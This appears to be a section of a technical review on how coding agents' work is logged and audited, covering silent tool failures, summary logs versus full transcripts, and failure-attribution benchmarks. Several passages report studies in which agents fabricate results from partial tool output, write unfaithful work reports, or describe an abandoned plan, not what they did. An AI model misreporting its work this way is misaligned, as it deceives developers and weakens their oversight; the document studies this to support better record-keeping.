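### Failures that look like ordinary results

A web service can ignore part of a request and still return a well-formed answer. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) queried a service that filters records by seniority and number of employees. A search for vice-presidents with the employee range written as `51,200` returned 28,417 results. Writing the range as `51-200` returned 160,884, exactly as many as leaving it out, so the server had evidently dropped the filter. Both responses had HTTP status 200, which indicates success, and neither had an error field. Even with a full record of the second call,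 a reader could find the mistake only by comparing it with another call or with the service's documentation.

Agents miss wrong or incomplete tool output more often than explicit errors. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents mostly reported outright refusals honestly, but made up results at rates of up to 38% when a faulty tool returned partial data. An engineer therefore most needs the tool's actual response when the agent is least likely to mention a problem.

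Empty output is easy to misread. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a run in which `cd`, the command for changing folders, failed at step 2 without printing anything. A successful `cd` usually prints nothing either. The agent went on to build a website in the wrong folder, and no sign of trouble appeared until step 23, when `git` reported that it was not in a repository. An engineer with a log of only error messages would start at step 23. If the log also included the working folder for each call, the engineer could trace the mistake to step 2.

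### Observations, interpretations and the size of an entry

In the pipeline example, the command's exit status of zero and its three lines of output are observations, while "the tests pass" is an interpretation. The observations are still correct after someone finds the failed test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also counts tool responses, test results and file digests (hashes of the files' contents) as observations. The model's explanation of any of these belongs in a separate field.

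Harnesses also interpret results. `grep` and `pgrep` both return status 1 when they find no match, but Claude Code treats that as a valid result for `grep` and a failure for `pgrep`. A field such as `success=false` therefore depends on the harness's rules, which may change in the next version. A log should keep the numeric exit status, which doesn't depend on those rules, even if it also keeps the label.

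A subagent's report is harder to classify because it reaches the main agent as a tool result, but a model wrote it. If the subagent writes that all the tests pass, the main conversation's log contains an interpretation where a reader expects an observation. The record needs a link from the report to the subagent's own calls. Claude Code marks the report as partial if the subagent reached its turn limit.

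*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* considers a single log entry for a plan, three tool calls, an edit and a test run too coarse, because a reader can't work out which action led to which result. An entry for every token is too fine. The monograph recommends that each entry cover the smallest unit in which one actor receives a defined input and produces an action or change that another component uses. In a coding agent, this is roughly one model reply or one tool call. The recommendation is based on practitioners' experience rather than a controlled comparison of log formats.

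Some tool calls need one log entry when they start and another when they finish. Suppose an agent asks a support system to open a ticket, the system creates it, and the harness crashes before saving the reply. If the harness logs calls only when they finish, the log contains no trace of the request. If it also logs the start of each call, an engineer would know to look for the ticket before trying again. Background commands need both entries for the same reason.

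The monograph also recommends recording a call's side effects and the files it produced, because a command can change many files before it returns an error. Long output can go into its own file, as long as the entry gives the file's size, hash and location and whether the text is complete. If the harness can't save the file, it should log the failure. Otherwise a later reader may assume the command printed nothing.

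## What summary logs and agents' own reports leave out

Few developers read the full record of a run. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they settle for "efficient, not perfect, oversight", such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so habits may differ elsewhere. A developer who works this way depends on the agent's final message, and two studies from autumn 2026 measured how much of a run such messages preserve.

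### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents in their own repositories. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and most come from Claude Code. A small language model split the agent's last message in each session into separate claims, and the researchers matched each claim to the log. A simple rule matched claims that named a file or command to the first tool call that involved it. A model matched most of the other claims, a little over half of the total.

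The main measure is omission, the share of tool calls that no claim refers to:

```
omission = 1 − (tool calls matched by a claim) / (all tool calls)
```

The mean across 5,115 sessions was 0.906, so a report mentions roughly one action in eleven.

The median omission of 0.949 mostly reflects how much shorter reports are than logs. Each claim can match only one tool call, so "I updated the twelve files that import the old module" counts as one action mentioned and eleven left out. The median session has 59 tool calls and the median report has four claims. With those numbers, omission can't fall below 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, however good the claims are.

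The researchers also measured recoverability. They gave a model only the report, asked it to list the actions the report implied, and compared the list with the log using six broad types of action, such as reading files, editing them and running commands. The mean score was 0.202 on a scale from 0 to 1 (an F1 score, which penalizes both missing and invented actions). Length limits this score too. A model that correctly lists only four of 59 actions scores about 0.13, close to the median of 0.143. Even a perfect score would only show that the model had recovered how many files the agent read, not which ones.

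Agents' reports leave out about as much when the work is good as when it is bad. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a developer can't judge the work by the length of the report.

### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the order of action types in the plan, the log and the report, using two further measures:

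```
divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan
repair     = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / length of report
```

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but skips the tests. Two of the three planned steps are in the log, so divergence is one third. If the report describes all three steps, all three match the plan but only two match the log, so repair is also one third. A positive repair value means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

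Agents' reports don't generally match the plan better than the log. Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, log and report, the median repair, or how much more closely the report matched the plan than the log, was zero, and repair was positive in 38.7% of sessions. But repair rose with the agent's divergence from its plan, with a correlation of 0.548. Reports tended to fit the log better when agents followed their plans exactly, and tended to resemble the abandoned plan when agents departed furthest from it. Developers therefore have the most reason to check the log when an agent has changed course.

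Both measures use the same plan and log, so part of the correlation may come from how the researchers built them, although controlling for the lengths of all three sequences barely changed the result. The measures also ignore content, so they treat a plan to edit one file as matching a report of editing another. Many sessions had no stated plan to compare.

The study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich does not establish how often agents' reports contain false claims. A model matched claims to tool calls and judged whether the log supported each one, and it rated 35.3% of claims as unsupported. The researchers then checked 99 of its judgments by hand, without seeing its verdicts. The model had found support for 67% of these claims, and the hand check found support for 36%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The researchers therefore drew no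 conclusion from the 35.3%. The true share of unsupported claims is probably higher, because the model marked too many as supported, but these data can't show by how much.

A model that matches claims to actions too readily distorts the omission figure less than the false-claim figure. It makes reports look more complete than they are, so the real omission would be a little higher. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* gives better evidence on false claims. Its annotators found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of 435 reports from the same collection. That percentage counts reports rather than claims, so it is not a corrected version of the 35.3%.

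### What a reader can work out from each record

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what readers learn from a report by asking the same questions of readers who had different records of the same run. Counting the actions a report mentions doesn't measure this directly.

The study used 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in Python projects with hidden tests for each fix. The agent received four instructions in turn: investigate without editing, fix the problem, run the tests and report, and assess the remaining risk. After each stage, a model extracted facts, including failures, decisions and risks, from the full record and turned a sample of them into questions with reference answers. A fresh copy of the model then answered the questions three times from each record. A model judge gave each answer full, half or no credit.

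The researchers sampled some kinds of fact more heavily than others, so they weighted each question by the number of facts it represented. If a stage had 20 eligible facts about failures and five of them became questions, each of the five counted four times. They kept 4,799 of 4,855 questions, dropping those that a reader could fully answer from the task description or could not answer at all from the full record. Dropping these questions favored the full record, but it added only about half a point to the gap.

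| What the reader had | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| A structured summary | 3,015 | 45.2% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Terminal scrollback | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full context without the model's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full context | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The main result is the 40.7-point gap between all the reports so far and the full context. Terminal scrollback closes about half of that gap. It is what a person would see by scrolling up through the session, where the program may have collapsed or cut long output.

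The top row is closest to the self-report a busy developer reads. Its score is low partly because many of the questions concern earlier stages. A summary written to a fixed schema scored nearly twice as high with only 18% more text. Agents could evidently write much better short reports than they do by default, though more than half of the questions still could not be answered from this summary.

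Xu and colleagues did not test a summary log, but one of their intermediate steps suggests how much one might help. The reports and the agent's running commentary together scored 54.5%. Adding the header of each tool call, without its output, raised the score to 63.9%. A log with one line per step therefore seems useful, but most of the remaining gap closed only when readers also had the outputs and the rest of the context.

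The full context in this experiment is a running history of the session, including the model's reasoning. Customers of commercial providers often can't read that reasoning, so 89.0% is a better guide than 92.7% to what their own records would allow. The experiment is strong evidence for keeping tool calls and their output, but it doesn't compare a session log with a per-call transcript, so it doesn't show how much recording the exact input of every call would add.

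The scores come from a model that read all 167,389 characters of the full context, about as much text as a short book. Few developers would read that much, so the scores don't describe what people would do. A single model, HY4-preview, wrote the questions, answered them and did much of the grading, but the result doesn't seem to depend on that choice. A separate set of questions and answers from DeepSeek models gave a gap of 39.8 points on the same runs. Two people also graded a sample of answers without knowing which record each answer was based on. Their grades gave a gap of 40.5 points, compared with 41.0 from the model's grades. The tasks are a bigger limitation because they were all in Python and easier than average for the researchers' own collection.

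The gap also remained when the agent succeeded. In the 30 of 37 tasks where the hidden tests confirmed the fix, readers scored 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full context after the last stage. The agent had just been explicitly told to assess the remaining risk, so this should have been the best moment for a complete report.

The agents could answer most of the questions themselves, scoring 93.6% when the researchers copied the session at each stage and asked them. This suggests that developers could save effort by asking the agent instead of reading the log, but only while the session and its context still exist, and only if they know what to ask. The agent's answer is also another self-report, so checking it requires the same records as checking the first one.

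### Mentioned, but not answerable

In one task in Django, a Python web framework, the agent wrote two scripts to test its fix. One stood in for `psql`, the PostgreSQL command-line client, and printed the settings it received. The other opened Django's database shell with and without a password. In its report, the agent mentioned using a fake `psql` for an end-to-end test. For one question, readers had to identify the scripts the agent had created and say what each one did. Readers with the full context answered correctly all three times, while readers with the reports never did.

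The report did fairly well on a measure such as omission, because it mentioned the test. But a developer would have learned very little from it about how to repeat the test or whether the test covered the case with a password.

Two people examined 195 of the facts that readers had failed to recover from reports. They attributed 55.4% and 59.2% of the gap to facts that the report mentioned in too little detail, and 42.1% and 33.7% to facts it didn't mention at all. The margins of error are wide enough that facts with too little detail might account for less than half of the gap. Very little of the gap came from readers missing a fact when the report gave enough information.

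Xu and colleagues also tried to repair such reports. Adding another mention of the missing fact made no detectable difference. Adding the relevant evidence from the log raised the score by 18.9 points more than the mention did. This gain is partly circular, because the researchers had access to the reference answer when they chose the evidence, and some of the added text nearly contained that answer. Excluding the cases where it did, the gain was 13.8 points.

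The two studies therefore correct each other. Measuring omissions makes reports look too thin when one claim describes many actions, and it can make them look too complete because a mention counts even if nobody could act on it.

### A summary is supposed to leave things out

One objection to both studies is that a summary is supposed to leave things out. A report that named every action would be as long as the log, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich themselves point out, and nobody would read it. Some of Xu and colleagues' questions concern details a developer may not mind missing. In a task on pytest, a Python testing tool, the agent temporarily removed its own patch to compare test results, hit a shell error before any test ran, restored the patch and tried again. Its reports gave only the results of the successful attempt, which seems reasonable.

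The reports also left out information that two models judged relevant to a supervisor. HY4-preview and a DeepSeek model labeled 200 questions by whether the fact in question would help a supervisor choose the next step, judge progress or assess risk, without access to the readers' scores. On the 125 questions that both models considered relevant, readers scored 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full context, a gap of 36.1 points.

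In another Django task in the study, the agent found that its change could cause a server error for sites with certain custom user classes. The error could occur when someone changed their password and then visited the site from another device, where Django would previously have logged them out. The reports did not convey that condition, which a developer would want to know when deciding whether to merge the change.

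The main weakness of this reply is that models produced the relevance labels and no person checked them. The two models agreed on 86.6% of the questions they both labelled, but each considered roughly three quarters of the questions relevant, and a busy developer might be stricter. With only 125 questions, the interval around the 36.1-point gap runs from 26.0 to 46.2. The data also don't settle whether agents choose sensibly what to report. In the labelled sample, the gap was larger for irrelevant questions than for relevant ones, which would mean that they do, but that order reversed under the DeepSeek labels after the researchers reweighted the sample to represent all the questions.

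Nobody has shown that facts missing from the reports led a person to a worse decision. The closest test used a model as the supervisor. Adding a missing fact changed the supervisor's next instruction 18.9 percentage points more often than repeating a fact it already had. However, only one of the seven new instructions the researchers inspected explicitly addressed the added fact.

Length explains only part of the problem. In another experiment, a model with access to the full context rewrote the reports at about their original length, and readers' scores rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. (These scores use different questions and a different averaging method, so they aren't directly comparable with the 52.0% above.) Telling the model to focus on the kinds of facts that reports usually lose didn't detectably improve scores further. Agents could therefore write more informative reports without making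 them longer, but those reports would still be a poor replacement for the record.

The objection is a good reason not to treat an omission of 0.906 as a failure by the agent, but a much weaker reason to keep only the report. A developer can keep both, reading the short report first and opening the full record when the report doesn't answer a question.

### Two cases of the wrong model name

Summaries can also be wrong about the few facts they keep. *SWE-PolyVision* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of software bugs whose descriptions include several screenshots. In one condition, the coding model couldn't receive images, but it could call a tool that passed a screenshot to two other models, one to transcribe the text and one to describe the picture.

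For every use of this tool, Wu and colleagues saved the image's identifier and hash, the question, the names of both models, the returned text and its length, the status and the time taken. They also had a table of totals for each run. When they compared the two, one column of the table still held an out-of-date identifier for the transcription model, while the per-call records listed `qwen3.5-ocr`. They treated the per-call records as authoritative and based no result on that column.

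The error caused no harm, but only because the individual records existed. Nothing would have looked wrong in the summary table alone, and anyone trying to repeat the experiment might have set up the wrong model. A summary table can easily become outdated like this if a program fills it from a configuration file instead of from the calls themselves.

The saved hashes also showed that some agents had used the tool on images they generated while working, not on the screenshots supplied with the task. In a count of tool calls, these would have looked like use of the supplied evidence. Because each record identified the exact image, the researchers could exclude those runs from the comparison.

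A more detailed record can still be wrong. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 60 Claude Code requests sent through a gateway, a proxy that can also choose the provider and model for each request. Claude Code's session log named the model as claude-sonnet-4-6 in every case, but the gateway had sent every request to MiniMax-M2.7, a different company's model. A compact routing log recorded the correct model, while an engineer relying on the complete conversation would have attributed the results to the wrong one.

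In both cases, the reliable name came from the component that sent the call to the model. Other copies of the name recorded what someone had configured or requested. This is another reason to log both names, as TRACE does.

### What summary logs do well

Monthly spending is easier to find in a summary log, which lists it in one column, than in full transcripts. Anthropic's monitoring documentation for Claude Code describes how a company can track costs by department, compare teams on a dashboard and set alerts, all without storing anyone's code or conversations. Trends are also easier to see in many brief records than in a few detailed ones. For example, TraceLab's data is enough to measure how often compaction happens, even without message text.

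Summary logs record usage and cost but not the reasons behind them. Hou and colleagues point out that a request with 10,000 input tokens could be a successful piece of work, a failed attempt in a long series of retries, or a request that a policy blocked. They also describe a scenario in which a team sends its larger tasks to a cheaper provider and cuts the price per request by 60%, but total spending rises over the next two weeks. The cost log shows both changes, but the team needs the sequence of calls and their results to find out whether the cheaper model was failing and retrying.

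A summary log also covers only the traffic that passes through the program that writes it. In Hou and colleagues' deployment, 6,684 of 6,775 requests (98.7%) used a subscription login that bypassed the gateway, so the gateway's log did not include them. The deployment was small, with 51 sessions, and the share could be quite different at another company. An administrator can check for this problem by comparing the number of requests in each log.

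A company's logs are likely to omit the content of model calls unless the company chooses to record it. OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many monitoring tools share, specifies what a program should record about each call. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* classes token counts as "Recommended" and the messages sent to the model as "Opt-In". Claude Code's traces also omit the content by default.

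A Claude Code trace is incomplete even with content logging turned on. The option for tool output covers only some tools and records output only when a call succeeds, so a call that raises an error leaves no output there. An engineer investigating a failure may find the output of every step except the one that failed. The trace does mark any text it has cut and give the original length.

A summary log is best used as an index to fuller records. A collection the size of AgentLogs is too large to read in order, but a log with one line per session lets an engineer find the run that cost ten times the usual amount, or the twenty runs that ended in the same error, and open only those. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) automates this with a system called STRACE. STRACE first records whether each run succeeded and which steps raised errors, and summarizes the failure patterns across the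 whole set. It then groups runs by the severity of their errors and the path they took, and selects representative ones for closer analysis. Since agents tend to fail in the same ways repeatedly, a small selection can cover most of the problems.

An index of this kind works only if each line leads to the right record. Hou and colleagues' two logs had no request identifier in common, so they matched entries by time, model name and token count, and they haven't measured how often the matches are wrong. A shared identifier avoids this guesswork. Claude Code attaches a session identifier to the events it exports, and for cloud sessions an administrator can turn one of the identifiers into a link to the transcript. The transcript must also still exist. By the time of a quarterly cost review, Claude Code will by default have deleted most of the local session files, so many of the expensive runs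 will have a log entry but no transcript.

The index is also only as reliable as the fields it uses. The failed test run that ended in `tail` had `success=true` in its summary line, so a search for errors would miss it. STRACE has a fallback for runs whose steps fail without raising an error, but a dashboard that filters on a success flag does not. An engineer can compensate by opening a few randomly chosen runs that appear successful, along with the ones the log flags.

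## Finding the cause of a failure

After using a summary log to identify a failed run, an engineer still has to find out what went wrong. An ordinary program often stops at the point of failure with an error message. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can instead fail silently and continue until it delivers a wrong result.

In failure attribution, Chen and colleagues look for the responsible component and the decisive step, the earliest point after which failure is inevitable:

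```
decisive step = smallest t such that every possible continuation after step t fails
```

Many other studies use a definition from Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, with all earlier steps unchanged. The two definitions can point to different steps in the same run.

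### A harmless error and a silent mistake

In a hypothetical run, a user asks an agent to fix a shop's checkout discount and run the checkout tests before finishing. The project also contains code for an older shop that nobody uses any more.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the function that calculates the discount | Two matches, `checkout/price.py` and `old_shop/price.py` |
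| 2 | Edit `old_shop/price.py` | File saved |
| 3 | Run the tests in `old_shop` | Error: a package is missing |
| 4 | Install the package | Success |
| 5 | Run the tests in `old_shop` again | 14 passed |
| 6 | Tell the user that the discount is fixed | Run ends |

The failure began in step 2, where the agent edited the wrong file. The edit succeeded, so an engineer who searches the log for "error" will miss it and find the missing package in step 3 instead. That is the first visible error, but it didn't affect the outcome because the agent dealt with it in step 4.

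Step 2 is decisive under the Who&When definition because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues' approach points to step 5, where the agent ran the wrong tests. Until then it could still have recovered, because the checkout tests would have failed and led it back to the right file. An engineer could act on either answer, by deleting the old shop's code or by having the harness run the checkout tests automatically.

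Taken literally, the formula would often place the decisive step at the end of the run, because a coding agent can undo almost any edit until it submits its work. Chen and colleagues avoid this by identifying which component was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. In the coding runs they labelled, most of the decisive steps come early.

An engineer can't tell from either definition why the agent chose the old file. As with the forbidden migration edit, the engineer needs the effective prompt to tell whether the model received both paths and chose the wrong one, or never received the right one because the harness had cut the search result.

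In real runs, too, a wrong answer can first appear several steps after the mistake that caused it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces a run from Who&When in which a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. Another overlooked *Demon Slayer* in that table at step 16, and the wrong answer, five instead of six, first appeared at step 19.

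Many steps can separate the original mistake from the failure it causes, and those steps can look worse than the mistake itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues call this "downstream contamination" in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). For example, a plausible but wrong argument to a tool may set off a series of error messages and failed retries, and a method that scores each step separately will tend to identify the last retry as the cause.

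### TraceElephant

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* compared agents' reports with their full context but did not establish how much the exact input of each call adds. TraceElephant, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues released in April 2026, comes closer to doing so.

Chen and colleagues ran three systems on public tasks and kept the 220 runs that failed. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, produced 85 of them, and Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team, produced 91. Both worked on general questions that often require web research. The other 44 came from SWE-agent, a single coding agent that worked on bugs from SWE-bench Verified. A component is one agent in the first two systems and a function, such as planning or tool use, in SWE-agent.

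A proxy between each system and its model saved every request and reply, producing a per-call transcript. For each step, the transcript contains the full input, the output and the name of the component that acted. For tool calls, it also contains the tool's name, arguments, output and status. Each run also has metadata describing the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and source code.

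Three people with experience debugging such systems then labelled the responsible component and the decisive step in each run. The researchers asked a model, GPT-4o by default, to identify both. In one version, the model read the whole record at once. In another, it worked as an agent that could list all the outputs and open the full input and output of any step before answering. It also had the correct answer to the task or, for coding runs, the test results. The researchers then repeated the experiment with parts of the record removed.

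| What the model could see | Component, opening steps as needed | Step, opening steps as needed | Component, reading all at once | Step, reading all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

The paper's headline result is that full traces improve accuracy "by up to 76%". This is the relative gain from 0.17 to 0.30, an increase of 13 percentage points, or about 29 more correct answers in 220 runs. Accuracy in naming the component rises from 0.54 to 0.66, a relative gain of 22%. The paper also describes the 76% as a drop in accuracy when information is missing, but going from 0.30 to 0.17 is a drop of 43%.

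Removing the inputs lowers step accuracy by 11 points and removing the metadata lowers it by 7, but removing both lowers it by only 13. The two probably overlap, because the agents' standing prompts appear in both. A copy of the configuration may therefore provide some of the benefit of complete inputs while taking up far less space.

The 13 points are at best a rough guide for coding agents, because the experiment pools all three systems and four fifths of the runs come from teams of agents. Each agent in a team receives its own selection of the conversation, so a reader who has only the outputs can't tell what any agent was given. Storing every input probably helps less with a single coding agent, whose session log already contains most of each input, at least until compaction.

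Given the complete record, the model found the decisive step in about 13 of the 44 SWE-agent runs (29.6%). It did equally well when it read the whole record at once. It found the step in only about three runs when it went through the record one step at a time and stopped at the first step that looked decisive. Letting it re-execute part of a run to test a candidate step raised the total from about 13 runs to about 15 (34.1%).

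Who&When, the earlier benchmark, has 184 failed runs and stores only what the agents wrote. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the runs come from 127 multi-agent systems, and the best accuracy in the original study was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the faulty step. Some methods in that study did worse than random guessing. When Chen and colleagues reduced their own records to outputs alone, their scores fell to about the same level, which suggests that the two sets of runs are similarly difficult.

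Chen and colleagues also judged that, in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the outputs. This is good evidence that some diagnoses need the inputs, though the outputs might be enough in up to 79% of cases.

### Storing everything and reading a little

Giving a model more text can also make its diagnosis worse. *LogDx-CI* (Oin, 2026) uses the logs of 35 failed runs of GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for building and testing code automatically. The median log has about 5,000 lines and the longest about 200,000. Oin compared 11 ways of preparing a log for a model, including leaving it unchanged, and asked three models to diagnose each failure in a single reply. Diagnoses scored higher for identifying the right type of fault and the relevant files and tests, and for quoting the log accurately, and lower for false claims and confident mistakes.

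| What the model received | Tokens per case | Single reply | With tools to query the raw log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 275,248 | 0.353 | 0.688 |
| Last 200 lines | 6,108 | 0.614 | 0.710 |
| Best filter | 19,844 | 0.670 | 0.747 |
| Heavily compressed log | 810 | 0.249 | 0.689 |

The best filter keeps lines that match common failure patterns, along with a few lines around each match, and uses a shorter extract if the result is still too long. It scores nearly twice as high as the raw log, partly because many raw logs are too long for the models to process, so the models give no diagnosis. The heavily compressed log led to a confident but wrong diagnosis in 13.3% of cases, compared with none for the raw log.

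Oin then gave one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tools to search the raw log and read parts of it, with a limit of five turns. Oin reports that the gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 0.42 to 0.059, though the scores in the paper's table give 0.061. The heavily compressed log, which had scored lowest, now scored almost the same as the raw log. The model recovered the missing text from the original, using 2.6 tool calls per case, compared with about one for the best filter. It could not have done this if the original had been deleted after compression.

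What to store and what to read are therefore separate decisions. The choice of what to store comes before the failure, when no one knows which line will matter, and text the harness discards can't be recovered. An engineer chooses what to read afterward, and can try other lines if the first ones don't help, as long as the rest of the log still exists. The raw log's poor score is a reason not to paste all of it into a prompt, but it doesn't justify deleting any of it.

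Oin's study is small and uses build logs rather than agent transcripts. A model drafted the reference answers and one person checked them. The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact scores, since Oin expects that more cases could move them by 0.05.

*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) presents a method for finding the cause of a coding agent's failure. It starts with the failing test, as a programmer might. A model reads the test and its error message and guesses which phase of the work went wrong. A program then folds the record, replacing each tool output with a short marker unless it contains a code change or a word such as "fail", "exception" or "traceback". Finally, a model investigates the folded record and can open any hidden output. On average, the program folds the output of 94.6% of steps, and the model reopens about a fifth of those.

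Wang, Xie and Huo tested this on RootSE, their collection of 102 failed runs by four coding agents, averaging 52 steps each. TrajAudit found the exact decisive step in 52.0% of runs, while the same model reading everything at once found it in 24.5%. Allowing an error of up to three steps raises TrajAudit's figure to 65.7%. Without the folding it falls to 38.2%, and without the initial guess from the test, to 34.3%.

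Folding improved accuracy but used more tokens. The complete method used about 138,000 per run, compared with 86,000 for the version without folding, because the model kept going back for parts it needed. The keyword rule can also hide relevant output. In the earlier example of tests piped through `tail`, the three remaining lines contain no word such as "fail", so the program would fold them. The model could still open that step if it had a reason to.

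*CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the model an index of the run instead of the raw log. The index is a tree in which a step that changes the project starts a new state, and steps that only inspect it stay under the current state. Each entry has a short summary, and the model chooses which evidence to open. Across three models, F1 scores for identifying the faulty steps were 46–48% with CodeTracer and 16–19% with the raw log. CodeTracer also used a little over half as many tokens.

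TrajAudit's 52.0% is well above the 29.6% for SWE-agent in TraceElephant, even though RootSE stores only the agent's reasoning, messages, actions and tool outputs, not the assembled inputs. The figures come from different runs and models, so they don't show that inputs are useless. RootSE is also a favorable sample, because the researchers began with 500 runs and dropped those with unclear tasks, tests for unstated requirements, or more than one failing test. Still, for a single coding agent with a clear task, a good method of reading a session log may be more useful than a poor method applied to a fuller record.

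### Newer methods and planted errors

Some recent papers report much higher accuracy. Deng and colleagues' system, DeFA, identifies which earlier results each step used and follows those links from a suspicious step back to its source. It finds the exact step in up to 80.3% of text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.86% on the same benchmark, using a small program that learns from labelled failures which words and text fragments tend to mark the decisive step.

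Who&When Pro inserts a single error into each run, so the error's exact location is known. On failures that arose naturally, DeFA's best result is 52.7% (on the original Who&When), and RecordRoute's accuracy is 27.06% (on TraceElephant).

Most of this difference seems to come from the runs rather than the methods. Deng and colleagues also had GLM-5.2 simply read each run in full, and it found 69.7% of the planted errors but only 17.9% of the natural ones. A planted error is probably easier to spot because it interrupts a run otherwise going well, whereas an agent that fails on its own may make several mistakes, none clearly more important than the others. Engineers mostly deal with natural failures, so the lower figures are a better guide to what they can expect.

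RecordRoute's 27.06% is a poor test of complete records, though, because the program reads at most 800 characters of each step. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested their method on the two multi-agent parts of TraceElephant without giving it the correct answers. With the better of two small models for each part, the method found the exact step in 35.66% of the Captain-Agent runs and about a quarter of the Magentic-One runs. These results are close to Chen and colleagues' starting results.

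Stronger models help. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on Who&When. The models found the exact step in 43–52% of the short runs, which average nine steps, and 25–39% of the long runs, which average 29. Every long-run score is a multiple of 1/28, which implies a very small test set, so that range is imprecise. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar top score of 34.48% on the long runs, using a method that turns each run into a structured graph before checking it for errors.

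These models had only the agents' outputs, and they still did far better than the 14.2% of the original study. The TraceElephant result may therefore not carry over to current models, since it rests mainly on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A stronger model might infer more of what is missing from an output-only log, which would shrink the benefit of storing inputs, but it might also make better use of the inputs, which would increase the benefit. Repeating the experiment with a current model would show which effect is larger.

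### Causes that remain hard to find

With natural failures, a model usually names the wrong step even when it has the complete record. When TrajAudit picked the wrong step, its choice was too late 81% of the time, and its answers came 14.5 steps late on average. It found only 19–26% of errors in the first fifth of a run, depending on the model, but 54–57% of those near the middle. If an agent misreads the task early on, everything it does afterward follows from that misunderstanding, so there is no visible point where good work turns bad. An engineer who finds nothing wrong at the suggested step should therefore look earlier, starting with the agent's first plan.

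A model sometimes considers the true cause of a failure but rejects it. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) studied agents that look for the root causes of faults in computer systems. When one model, Qwen3.7-Plus, named the wrong cause, it had considered the true one in 84–95% of cases. More data won't necessarily fix that kind of error. A list of the candidates the model rejected, with the evidence for each, would be more useful because a person could reconsider them.

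Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to find the decisive step in a run from a small open model's internal activity as it read the run. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe was right on 47.62% of the short runs, while the model's own answers were right on 14.29% at best. Part of the gap may be because only the probe learned from labelled examples.

People also disagree about which step was decisive. In TraceElephant, the annotators' agreement before discussion was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the component (Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like Cohen's kappa), even though they had the complete record, the source code and at least a year's experience each. They then discussed the cases until they all agreed, but a label that needed discussion is a weaker standard than a failing test, so some of the model's "wrong" answers may be defensible.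 Ambiguous labels can't explain most of the errors, though, because the annotators agreed with one another far more than the model agreed with them.

Agreement was higher in the two collections made up entirely of coding runs, with a kappa of 0.78 for RootSE and 0.73 for CodeTracer's. Working backward may have helped CodeTracer's annotators agree. They started from the failing test's output and asked at each point which earlier decision had led to the problem, until they reached a step with no error before it. A developer can do the same with any record that contains the tool output. RootSE's annotators also corrected the labelled step in 30 runs and let the agent continue, and all 30 succeeded. The labelled steps evidently mattered, although correcting a different step might have worked too.

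A mistake in the record may also have done no harm. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 coding runs by four models that anyone can download and run, which makes their reasoning readable. A model extracted every statement in the reasoning that could be checked against the task or the existing code, about 191 per run, and an agent running on the same model checked them. At least 9.6% were false. But 96.7% of the successful runs also contained false statements. These runs usually succeeded anyway because the agent later corrected itself or its code didn't depend on the mistake.

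The researchers traced 127 of the 188 incorrect patches to the false statements, though only about one in 26 of the false statements in failed runs caused a failure. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a method to check the settings for Redis, a data store, and wrote in its reasoning that the program would call the method when it loaded the settings. But the program checked only the top level of its settings, so it never called the method and accepted invalid values. When the researchers corrected a harmful statement just before the agent submitted its work, the agent fixed the related defect 89.0% of the time.

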